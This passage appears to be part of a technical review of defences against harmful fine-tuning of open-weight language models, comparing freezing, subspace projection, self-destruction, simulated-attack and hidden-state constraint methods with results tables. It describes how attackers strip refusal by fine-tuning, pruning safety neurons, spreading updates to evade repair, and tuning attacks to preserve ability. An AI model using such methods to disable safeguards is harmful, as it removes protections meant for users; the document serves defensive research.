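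Lee and colleagues found signs of such a bypass in Llama-3.1-8B when they replaced the attacked model's hidden state with the aligned model's, one layer at a time. After an unrestricted attack, replacing the state at layer 15 restored refusal. After an attack with layers 0 to 17 frozen, replacing it at layers 18, 21 or 24 did not restore refusal, and the replacement worked only from layer 27 or 28.

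The unrestricted attack had also changed the upper layers, but those changes alone did not stop the model from refusing once it received a clean hidden state at layer 15. With the lower layers frozen, training disabled refusal through the upper layers instead. Freezing only the first six layers, which left layer 15 trainable, did not move the recovery point. The damage moved only when freezing blocked the layers where it had previously occurred, as the alternative-pathways hypothesis predicts.

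### The search for a safety subspace

A defender could look for directions, as Safe LoRA and SaLoRA do, instead of individual weights or layers. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether any such directions are specific to safety. They ran four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models, the largest with seven billion weights.

For each weight matrix, they took the change that alignment had made to the base model and ranked its output directions by how much of the change each accounted for. Let the columns of U be the top k directions. The matrix

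P = UUᵀ

projects onto the subspace they span. For a later fine-tuning update Δ, the energy-kept ratio is ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖², the share of its squared length inside that subspace. The researchers compared these subspaces with random ones of the same size. They also repeated the tests with directions from base models that they had trained only on safe answers.

In the first experiment, each aligned model was fine-tuned on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. The harmful updates were no more concentrated in the top alignment directions than the mathematical ones. For both, the amount of the update's energy captured by these directions rose in proportion to their number, as it did for random subspaces.

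The directions did differ in their effect on behaviour. The next table shows the results of keeping only the part of an update that lies in half of the available directions. Accuracy is measured on school mathematics after training on mathematics. Harm is a judge's score from 1 to 5 after training on harmful answers.

| Model | Accuracy: aligned → full update | Top half | Random half | Harm: aligned → full update | Top half | Random half |
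|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

On every model, the top alignment directions preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harm than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is being trained to do. This casts doubt on Safe LoRA's assumption that the part of an update along the alignment directions is the safe part to keep.

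The researchers describe the two effects as equal, but the figures suggest that the effect on harm is larger. Averaged over the five models, the top half kept about 12 percentage points more of the gain in accuracy than a random half, and about 24 points more of the rise in harm. The accuracies differ by only one to three points, so rounding and chance could account for much of the difference between 12 and 24 points. If the difference is real, removing the top directions should reduce harm more than skill.

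In the second experiment, the researchers mixed 20% harmful answers into the mathematics data, which is close to what a fine-tuning service might face. Training on the mixture raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5 7B from 74% to 81% and its harm score from 1.30 to 1.96. They then deleted the part of each model's update that lay in the top alignment directions. As they deleted more, accuracy and harm fell together. Deleting random directions reduced harm at about the same rate but lowered accuracy more slowly, so it was a slightly better defence.

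### Overlap between updates and between hidden states

These results leave open the possibility that safety occupies some other subspace. The third experiment therefore compared the main directions of different updates with one another. If the columns of Q and R are orthogonal unit vectors that span subspaces of k and m dimensions, their overlap is

‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m)

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces of dimensions k and m in a d-dimensional space, its expected value is max(k, m)/d. The floor and a wall of a room share one of their two directions, so their overlap is 0.5, which is below the two-thirds expected for random planes in three dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap of two random planes is about 0.0005.

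Alignment builds refusal and harmful fine-tuning destroys it, so if a safety subspace existed, the updates from both should use it heavily. Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. But the largest overlap was between the harmful and mathematical updates in the aligned models, and between the safety and mathematical updates in the models trained only on safe answers.

The harmful and mathematical runs began from the same weights, which might explain the first of these results but not the second. A more serious limitation is that the measure counts every direction in a subspace equally. If two updates each have 500 main directions and share only one, which controls refusal, that direction adds 0.002 to their overlap. The experiment is therefore good evidence against safety having a large region of its own, but weak evidence against it having a very small one.

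The fourth experiment applied the same measure to hidden states recorded for 5,000 mathematics problems and for 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets. The hidden states for the harmful datasets sometimes overlapped more with those for the mathematics problems than with each other. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that models do not process safe and unsafe prompts in separate regions.

Two groups of hidden states can be easy to tell apart even when the subspaces they span overlap. Suppose harmless prompts produce the hidden states (1, 5) and (−1, 5), and harmful ones produce (1, −5) and (−1, −5). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates the harmless states from the harmful ones.

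Hidden states in real models do separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that scores each hidden state along one direction, on the aligned Llama-3.1-8B. They then applied it to versions that harmful fine-tuning had broken. In each of 24 tests, it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least 89% of the time. Much of this separation comes from vocabulary, since a classifier given only which words a prompt contained reached 83% to 85%. Base models that had never learned to refuse separated the prompts almost as well as their aligned versions.

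A model can therefore represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without acting on it. Wei and colleagues saw a similar gap in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where more than half of the attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet for the same loss of general ability, removing the most accurate heads damaged refusal less than removing the selected weights.

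### Where the findings agree

Wei and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues both found that the directions with the most influence on safety also strongly influence everything else. Their results otherwise seem to contradict each other. Wei and colleagues obtained a selective set only by subtracting what safety shared with ordinary ability, and Ponkshe and colleagues made no such subtraction. Neither group reports a direct comparison, which would take the directions left after the subtraction, delete them from a contaminated update, and measure skill and harm again.

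They also studied different objects. A set of individual weights defines a subspace along the axes of parameter space, whereas the main directions of an update usually combine many weights. Suppose a matrix has two weights, only the first matters for refusal, and the ranked directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). A change to the first weight alone then has half its energy in each direction, so keeping or deleting whole ranked directions would never isolate it. The second pair of experiments, on overlap, would also have trouble isolating such a weight if many others changed at the same time. The directions that Ponkshe and colleagues tested therefore do not establish that no linear subspace isolates safety. They also did not examine non-linear structure, which they note as a limitation, though their weight-space results held for a model trained with preference optimisation and for single layers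 of one Qwen model.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept other researchers' finding that editing a few directions in a particular model's hidden states can switch refusal on or off. But they dispute that these directions are specific to safety and that they stay valid as the weights change. The sensitive subspace rotates during fine-tuning, which gives some support to the second objection.

The harmful update can be a more promising place to look, because a provider has it once training is over. Lee and colleagues found that a short attack on the attention matrices concentrated its effect in very few directions. Deleting the two largest from each matrix's update brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% on four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the repair recovered only 74% of the original refusal rate when the attack also trained the other matrices, and 35% when it ran for eight passes instead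 of three. The repair recovered nothing when an attacker deliberately spread the update over more directions, so harmful training doesn't depend on the small, identifiable subspace it often uses.

That distinction also explains the freezing results. An attacker who removes weights has to find only one set that refusal depends on, while a defender who freezes weights has to cover every set through which training could make the model comply. Finding a small safety-critical set therefore helps the defender only if no alternative exists. Lee and colleagues compare this with research on editing facts in language models, where the layer that appears to store a fact is not the best one to edit.

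### Spreading refusal over more neurons

If a small critical set makes refusal fragile, a developer could try to train a model that doesn't depend on one. Wei and colleagues suggested making safety-critical regions harder to isolate, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried something similar in *Addition by Subtraction*. They identify the neurons, defined as whole columns of a weight matrix, that respond most differently to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They then switch these neurons off in stages, most important first, while using preference optimisation to teach the remaining network to refuse. Finally, they switch the neurons back on.

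They tested four models with two to eight billion weights against an attack that finds and removes safety neurons, about 1% of neurons per round. They used StrongREJECT to score the most harmful answer to each prompt across all rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Original, 5 rounds | Hardened, 5 rounds | Hardened, 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
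| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Tripling the number of rounds helped the attacker only a little. Scores for an attack that deletes a single refusal direction from the hidden states also fell, from 0.57–0.80 to 0.05–0.30. The hardened models rarely refused harmless requests, and most of their general benchmark scores changed by less than four points.

Extra refusal training could explain some of this improvement, so Dashtbani and Dmitrienko repeated the training on Gemma without switching off any neurons. The attack then scored 0.52. It scored 0.50 when they switched off random neurons, 0.38 when they switched off all the safety neurons at the start, and 0.23 with the full method, which switches off the safety neurons gradually. Most of the improvement therefore depended on both targeting the safety neurons and switching them off gradually. They did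 not measure how widely refusal had spread, because methods for finding safety neurons are too imprecise.

They also excluded fine-tuning attacks from their threat model, and resistance to pruning does not imply resistance to fine-tuning. In the toy model, suppose the contribution a = 2 now comes from ten groups of weights, each supplying 0.2. Removing one group leaves 1.8, and the model still refuses. But training can lower b to −1.5 as before, and the model then complies even though all ten groups are intact. The model that Li and colleagues trained to judge its own text throughout pretraining is a reason for caution, because harmful fine-tuning still broke it once the provider's extra measures were gone.

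Spreading refusal across the network may still slow fine-tuning if training has to overcome more independent contributions. An experiment on the hardened models could test this. But spreading refusal would also make freezing less practical, because a provider would have to freeze more of the network to cover everything involved in refusal, leaving its customers less to train.

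## Whether defences hold when training continues

A developer can only test a defence against attacks of a fixed length, but anyone who downloads the model can train it for as long as they like. Resistance for 300 steps is good evidence of resistance for 3,000 if the defence creates a lasting obstacle to harmful training, but not if it only disrupts the first few hundred steps. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues continued the same attack for 3,375 steps and measured the model along the way.

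### What each defence prepares for

They first surveyed fifteen defences that developers apply before release. Twelve use what they call anchoring, which tries to preserve safe behaviour when someone trains the model on harmful data. One of these is VAA, from *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025). The other three use self-destruction, which lets harmful training go ahead but makes it ruin the model's general abilities. These are *CTRAP* (2025), *SDD* (2025) and SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026).

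The fifteen defences rely on four templates for the loss function. Each template contains a limited stand-in for the attacker:

| Template | Stand-in for the attack | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | A shift in the weights or hidden states, up to a fixed size | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA |
| Scrambled representations | The hidden states that harmful text produces before release | RepNoise |
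| Simulated attack | One or more steps of harmful training | Booster, TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupled behaviour | The link between harmful and ordinary training at the released weights | SEAM, SDD |

A real attack can exceed what any of these defences was trained against. It can shift the hidden states further than the limit used in Vaccine's training, or take more than the single step that Booster simulates, and nothing maintains the protection after release. The defences can therefore fail, but they won't necessarily, since a model trained against one step might still withstand a thousand.

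VAA refines the first template. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* found that fine-tuning makes a model forget some refusal examples more easily than others, and that many of the easily forgotten ones are the same across model architectures. VAA runs a trial attack, separates the examples the model forgets from those it remembers, and gives the forgotten ones more weight during alignment. It had the lowest harmful score at every number of fine-tuning passes the paper tested, though more passes still increased the risk of harmful answers.

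### Making harmful training ruin the model

SEAM tries to make the harmful and ordinary gradients point in opposite directions. Let gₐ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. During alignment, SEAM adds the term

cos(gₐ, g_b)

to the loss, so training pushes the cosine towards −1. Suppose a model has two weights, with gₐ = (3, 4) and g_b = (−6, 2). The product of the two gradients is −10. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step of harmful training lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.10. An attacker who keeps going pays this price repeatedly, for as long as the gradients stay opposed.

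A short attack might succeed before the damage adds up, so SEAM also raises the harmful loss in advance, which means the attacker needs more steps. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and this training also turned out to protect the model's general abilities. Without the cosine term, attacks left those abilities almost intact, so the self-destruction comes from that term.

Wang and colleagues built the defence for Llama-2-7B using seven of the fourteen harm categories in BeaverTails, then attacked it with 1,000 examples from the other seven. In the table, harm is the average classifier score from 0 to 100, and ability is the average accuracy on four general benchmarks.

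| Learning rate | Harm, undefended | Harm, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5 | 1.5 | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2 | 0.0 | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 79.6 | 0.0 | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9% | 26.6% |

At high learning rates the model collapses, as intended. But at 5 × 10⁻⁵, harm stays low while ability barely falls, so self-destruction can't fully explain the low harm. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if harm exceeds 10 and ability exceeds 30%. None of the eleven attacks in their main comparison compromised the model, even with 10,000 harmful examples, but the weakest attack in this table narrowly does.

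The gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but both change as training moves the model. Ordinary data in the mix could also repair some of the damage. Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on mixed data containing up to 20% harmful examples, and it did well. At 20%, harm was 9.5, compared with 76.6 without the defence, and ability stayed at 50.8%. They did not test attacks designed to learn a harmful task while preserving the model's abilities, which they leave for future work.

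CTRAP combines self-destruction with a simulated attack. The developer computes the weights that one step of harmful fine-tuning would produce, then trains the model so that those weights would make it answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. In *CTRAP*'s own tests, the measure of collapse rose as the model learned harmful material. It rose more slowly when the data mixed harmful and harmless examples, and stayed low when all the data was harmless.

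SDD, which needs no simulated attack, trains the model to answer harmful requests with good text on an unrelated subject. A request for help with fraud, for example, might produce a useful passage about gardening. Harmful fine-tuning has to make those good answers less likely, which should also damage the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions. *SDD* concludes that this effectively prevents harmful output without affecting users with harmless purposes.

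### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences: Vaccine, Booster, VAA, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method that searches for weights around which the harmful loss is flat. They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B, and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs. They also attacked the four undefended models in the same way.

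Each attack used LoRA and made three passes over 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples, with no ordinary data. The researchers saved 21 checkpoints per run, close together at first and further apart later. They scored each checkpoint for harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, and for capability by average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of training than at release. Their harmfulness scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The attack can also make a defended model more capable. With Vaccine on Llama-2, capability rose from 0.451 to 0.537 while harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

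Six different methods made almost no difference to the final Llama-3.1 model, which scored nearly the same with each of them. This is stronger evidence than the rise in every run, because one of those rises was only 0.022.

The runs are less informative about how long the defences lasted. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first pass through the data, over the same range of training data as in the undefended model, so any delay was often small. The learning rate also rose from zero over the first 337 steps. A low harmfulness score at step 100 may therefore reflect the low learning rate up to that point, and an attacker who planned for only 100 steps would have used a different schedule.

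Each run used a single random seed, and all used the same dataset. The six defences did not include SEAM or any defence that scrambles representations. The researchers also had to adapt the unlearning method, which was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, so its results apply to the adapted version.

### Runs in which the attack failed or did damage

VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception. The model's harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. But its capability was only 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for undefended Zephyr, and it fell to 0.378 by the end of the attack at the highest rate.

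StrongREJECT measures usefulness, so a less capable model can score low even if it has stopped refusing. But low capability alone may not explain the result. VAA on Qwen3 began with a similar capability of 0.455 and lost some of it as harmfulness rose, yet its harmfulness still reached 0.363 at the highest learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues point out that even three passes are limited training, so they can't tell whether VAA on Zephyr would withstand a longer attack.

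Over the rest of the run on Qwen3, harmfulness fell from its peak to 0.241, and capability ended at 0.255, close to guessing. Although VAA is an anchoring defence, here it left the attacker with a barely capable model, which is the intended effect of self-destruction defences.

CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse under attack, but it caused only a mild collapse in Zephyr. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss an attacker might easily accept. CTRAP was built around one simulated step of fine-tuning, while the attack ran for 3,375 steps.

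### Attacks that must preserve ability

A self-destructing model does not work as a defence if an attack can make it harmful without triggering the damage. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for such attacks in *TamperBench*, a standard set of tests for open-weight models. For each model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by more than a tenth.

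Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 models, including five that other researchers had hardened. Each model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack. They then applied seven defences to three models of about eight billion parameters each. On two of these models, the average score across the malicious attacks with SDD or Booster was within 0.04 of the average without a defence. Harmful training need not ruin a model defended with SDD, because the search over attack settings found some that left most of the model's ability intact.

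TAR did slightly better on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lowering the average from 0.85 to 0.79, but had no effect on the other two models. The version that TAR's developers released lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack it answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

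Hossain and colleagues also compared a weak attack with a strong one. They limited the weak attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned each defence to resist it. On Qwen3-8B, tuned Booster cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the strong attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82. The attacks differed in their share of harmful data as well as their length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra steps. It does show that a defence can work very well against the attack it was tuned for and still give almost no protection against a stronger one.

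### When the same budget gives different results

Resistance can be unreliable even without longer training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published in 2025, re-examined two early defences whose developers had claimed they could survive long attacks. The developers of one, RepNoise, had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code presented the examples in the same order each time. When the later researchers shuffled the order and ran the attack five times, at two of the three learning rates the worst run left the model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

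The TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of training. The re-examination ran three of that paper's own 1,000-step attacks on the TAR model, each with five random seeds. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions started near 25%, the level of guessing. The most successful run of each attack raised it above 60%, close to the score before TAR removed the knowledge.

The training records suggest that some runs failed because very large gradients in the first few steps made the loss jump, and the model often never recovered. With a gentler start, the loss did not jump and the attack succeeded consistently. TAR therefore seems to have relied partly on breaking the attacker's training early, as SpecDef does deliberately. Testing such a defence for thousands of steps adds little if the first few have already ruined the run.

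The same work proposes that developers state the limits of a defence, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating does not cover longer attacks or other tools.

### Constraints that hold until the model learns

The defences tested over 72 runs all act before release. Lisa and LDIFS apply a penalty throughout fine-tuning, but they also failed when Huang and colleagues trained for longer in *Antidote*. The next table shows the harmful score and the accuracy on the customer's task for Llama-2-7B trained on school mathematics mixed with 20% harmful data.

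| Passes | No defence | Lisa | LDIFS | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5, 21.0% | 55.4, 4.5% | 56.7, 4.9% | 61.5, 13.6% |
| 5 | 78.9, 25.8% | 54.8, 4.5% | 61.5, 5.0% | 66.8, 17.8% |
| 10 | 79.9, 26.5% | 71.5, 21.7% | 64.9, 5.7% | 66.6, 19.8% |
| 20 | 77.8, 21.9% | 73.2, 21.9% | 68.5, 6.1% | 65.3, 16.1% |
| 40 | 78.7, 24.6% | 75.0, 24.4% | 72.4, 6.1% | 63.6, 13.9% |

Lisa kept the harmful score down for the first five passes, but the model learned almost no mathematics during them. Between the fifth and tenth passes, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 21.7%, and the harmful score rose with it. Lisa's early resistance therefore came mostly from preventing the model from learning anything. LDIFS kept the harmful score lower at 20 and 40 passes, but the model never learned the task.

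Huang and colleagues' method, Antidote, avoids the problem by acting after training ends. It ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of its inputs on harmful examples, then sets the highest-ranked weights to zero. In the mathematics runs, it zeroed 5% of the weights. The harmful score did not rise steadily with the number of passes, but it remained high. A nearly untrained model scored about 53, so at 40 passes Antidote removed a little over half of the rise above that score, while lowering accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Like Safe LoRA, it is useful only to a provider.

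### Preparing for a longer attack

If defences fail because they rehearse attacks that are too short, a developer could rehearse longer ones. PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), does this by running 300 steps of harmful training and recording the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps to minimise

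αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ)

where L is the loss on refusals. The first term teaches the model to refuse even after the recorded attack, and the second keeps it refusing before one. The developer repeats the cycle 15 times with a fresh attack in each. Reusing δ for 1,000 steps makes a long simulated attack affordable, whereas TAR computes new ones for every update.

The researchers also derived a limit on how far the gradient used in this training can differ from the one that would best prepare the model for a real attack. For a real attack of T steps and a simulated one of S steps, the relative error is at most about

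η[M₋T + M₊G(T − S)]

Here η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ bound how fast the gradients of the harmful and refusal losses can change, and G bounds the ratio of their lengths. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term, but the first term grows with the length of the real attack, however long the simulation is. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a longer attack, though it doesn't prove that one will succeed either, since it is only an upper limit on the error.

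PATCHER's main tests used full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on data that was 20% harmful. The average attack success rate on three benchmarks was 21%, compared with 51% after ordinary refusal training. Simulating only 50 attack steps when building the defence gave poor protection. Simulating 300 gave much better protection, and the gains levelled off beyond that. The researchers also varied the length of the actual attack and report that PATCHER's advantage over other methods stayed consistent as the steps increased. This is the best evidence that a defence can work against attacks longer than the one its developer simulated.

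Other changes to the attack weakened PATCHER's protection considerably. Doubling the learning rate raised the attack's success rate to 45%, and a fivefold increase raised it to 64%, compared with 57% and 80% after ordinary refusal training. Protection also declined as the attacker used more distinct examples. The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time with LoRA at the higher of two learning rates. The main comparison used a much smaller model and far more ordinary data than Zloczower and colleagues did, so the results don't show how PATCHER would have done in their runs.

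The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends on the judge. The 51% and 21% above came from Qwen3-Max. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the same comparison, ordinary refusal training scored 21.6% and PATCHER 16.9%. With three other judges, the improvement likewise fell from well over half to about a quarter. PATCHER still came first with every judge, but its lead was small enough that random variation between runs could account for much of it.

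### Which explanation fits

Most of the rival explanations predict that protection will erode under longer training, so we can't choose between them from erosion alone. The redundancy argument gets the least support from the 72 longer attacks. It explains how training gets round a constraint that is still in force, but these attackers faced no constraint and could undo what the developer had done. Lisa and LDIFS are more relevant to the argument, but both use soft penalties, so training may have overcome the penalty instead of going round it.

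Some defences slow an attacker down more than others. Overcoming TAR took many more steps in the biology tests discussed earlier, but most of the 72 models became harmful after roughly as much training as the undefended ones.

Zloczower and colleagues favour a local explanation, in which each defence protects the model only near its released weights or along a short simulated path, and further training moves the model out of that region. This is close to the curvature argument, which predicts that harmfulness will stay low at first and then rise rapidly. Their 21 checkpoints could help to test that prediction, but the learning rate also rises at the start of training, which would produce a similar curve. Plotting harmfulness against the accumulated learning rate instead of the number of steps would remove most of that ambiguity. Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and capability,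 but not how the gradients changed. Distance alone is also an unreliable sign that a model has left the safe region, since Lu and colleagues' model became harmful while staying at an almost constant distance from its aligned weights.

Shallow alignment has the most direct support. On Llama-3.1, six defences led to almost the same final harmfulness, as they would if all of them had left the harmful ability in place. This isn't conclusive, because 9,000 harmful examples might also have taught the model anything it lacked. Tests with harmless data give stronger evidence because, as with circuit breaking, the data couldn't have supplied what was supposedly lost. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* found that 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers in the RepNoise model, and that training the TAR model on biology text whose content TAR was meant to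 preserve restored much of the hazardous knowledge.

This account explains VAA on Zephyr least well. The model's harmful ability may be intact but unusually hard to recover, or VAA may have damaged the model so much that it can't write a useful harmful answer. Training the model on ordinary data until its capability recovers, then repeating the attack, would help distinguish these explanations.

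## Whether constraining the final hidden state closes the gap

Lu and colleagues argue that redundancy defeats constraints inside the network, but that every route to a harmful answer passes through the final hidden state, so they propose constraining that state instead. Their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), did far better in their tests than the defences they compared it with. But SBR fixes the final hidden state for only a few prompts, so a form of the redundancy argument applies to it too.

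### How the method works

A language model chooses each token from a single vector. Let h be the final hidden state and let wₜ be the embedding of token t, a vector of the same length. The score of token t is

score(t) = h · wₜ

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. Suppose there are only two tokens, "I", which begins a refusal, and "Here", which begins a harmful answer. Their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If h = (3, 1), the scores are 3 and 1, and the model begins with "I" 88% of the time. Every setting of the earlier weights that produces this h gives the same 88%, so if h is held fixed for this prompt, redundancy inside the network no longer helps the attacker.

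This holds only if the embeddings stay fixed, as Lu and colleagues assume, so the provider has to keep customers from training them. Chen and colleagues taught a base model to refuse by training only the embedding matrix, and training it again could presumably reverse the change.

Before the customer's training starts, the provider runs the aligned model on K harmful prompts, called anchors, and stores the final hidden state at the last token of each. At every training step, it runs the current model on the same prompts and minimises

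task loss(θ) + (λ/K) Σₓ ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h₀(x) is the stored state for anchor x. Lu and colleagues set λ to 50 and drew eight anchors at random from a list of 24. The extra computation lengthened training by 7%. The formula adds up the squared differences over all 4,096 coordinates, but the paper calls the result a mean squared error, which would make the penalty 4,096 times weaker for the same λ. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the published code.

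### Results on four tasks

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 20 passes over data that was 10% harmful. Each cell in the table gives the harmful score, then the score on the customer's task. The task score is accuracy, except on AlpacaEval, where it is the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's.

| Method | Sentiment | News topics | School mathematics | AlpacaEval | Average |
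|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.8, 94.6 | 69.7, 91.0 | 71.1, 82.8 | 74.2, 43.9 | 70.70, 78.07 |
| Vaccine | 61.4, 92.6 | 61.5, 89.3 | 64.3, 75.1 | 62.9, 36.4 | 62.53, 73.34 |
| Booster | 59.8, 92.9 | 63.7, 89.8 | 71.5, 76.2 | 54.3, 35.8 | 62.33, 73.66 |
| Lisa | 52.5, 94.3 | 58.7, 89.6 | 40.4, 72.2 | 58.2, 37.9 | 52.45, 73.50 |
| DeepAlign | 25.9, 93.1 | 30.1, 89.4 | 20.7, 88.0 | 23.7, 33.6 | 25.10, 76.04 |
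| SBR | 5.8, 94.2 | 5.1, 90.1 | 5.6, 82.6 | 6.2, 45.8 | 5.68, 78.17 |

SBR lowered the harmful score to about 6 on every task, and the model learned each task about as well as without a defence. SBR's small lead on AlpacaEval means little, because the test had only 105 prompts, so a difference of two points is about two answers.

The protection also held when Lu and colleagues varied the attack. With 5% to 30% harmful data, SBR kept the harmful score between 4.1 and 8.2 on Llama, between 5.4 and 6.5 on Qwen2.5-7B, and between 4.2 and 10.3 on Gemma-1.1-7B. (Three of Vaccine's four harmful scores on Qwen, and its average, are identical to those on Llama, apparently a copying error that doesn't affect the SBR figures.) In the longer training run, where the other defences' scores rose above 30 within ten passes, SBR remained effective for all 50 passes, or about 1,560 steps.

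A single anchor lowered the harmful score on the sentiment task from 67.8 to about 6 in three runs with different random anchors. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues similarly restored the alignment of five models with one safety example each, however many harmful examples the models had been fine-tuned on. So a very small amount of safety data can have a broad effect, during harmful training or after it.

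### Why the last layer matters

Lu and colleagues tested whether the location of the constraint matters by moving it to earlier layers. The harmful score was 76.8 with the constraint at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30 and 5.8 at layer 32, the last. They explain that each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so the layers above a constrained one can still add what a harmful answer needs. The fall from 76.8 to 55.9 fits this explanation, since a later constraint leaves fewer layers above it. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers of the same model, the damage moved to the upper ones.

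This ablation is better evidence for where SBR applies its penalty than the earlier stress test on hidden states. That test used a λ of 0.5, compared with SBR's 50, and SBR protects poorly when λ is 5 or less. A weak penalty could explain part of the failure in that test. The ablation appears to have used a λ of 50 throughout, though the same λ may not be equally strict at every layer, because the norms of hidden states usually grow with depth.

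The ablation doesn't show that the constraint has to act on a hidden state. At the last layer, constraining h is nearly the same as constraining the next token's probabilities. SafeGrad constrains those probabilities directly and gets similarly low harmful scores, though on a different model, and Lu and colleagues did not compare the two methods. SBR is also the only defence in the table that uses harmful prompts at every step of the customer's training, which could account for part of its lead. Training on the same eight prompts with ordinary refusals, or matching the aligned model's output probabilities on them, would show how much constraining the hidden state contributes.

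### DeepAlign and other constraints on the output

DeepAlign also acts on the output. It is Lu and colleagues' name for the method that Qi and colleagues developed from their finding about the first few tokens, and which other papers call constrained SFT. It needs no anchors, because it applies to the customer's own examples and slows learning on any token whose probability has already risen well above its original value. For token t of a training answer, let r be the current model's probability divided by the aligned model's. DeepAlign multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by

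2 / (1 + r^βₜ)

At the start, r = 1 and the factor is 1, so training proceeds normally. Once the token is ten times as likely, the factor is 0.02 if βₜ = 2 but 0.89 if βₜ = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest. The model can therefore learn the body of an answer almost freely but can't easily learn a new opening.

In Qi and colleagues' own tests, ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat to 88.9%, compared with 4.6% under DeepAlign. DeepAlign usually reduced performance on harmless tasks only slightly, though accuracy on school mathematics fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

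Lu and colleagues suggest that DeepAlign harms tasks with one-token answers, such as sentiment labels, because it restricts the token the customer wants to change. But DeepAlign lost only about 1.5 points on each of the two classification tasks in their table. Most of its deficit came from AlpacaEval, where it fell ten points below the undefended model. On mathematics, it did better than any other method.

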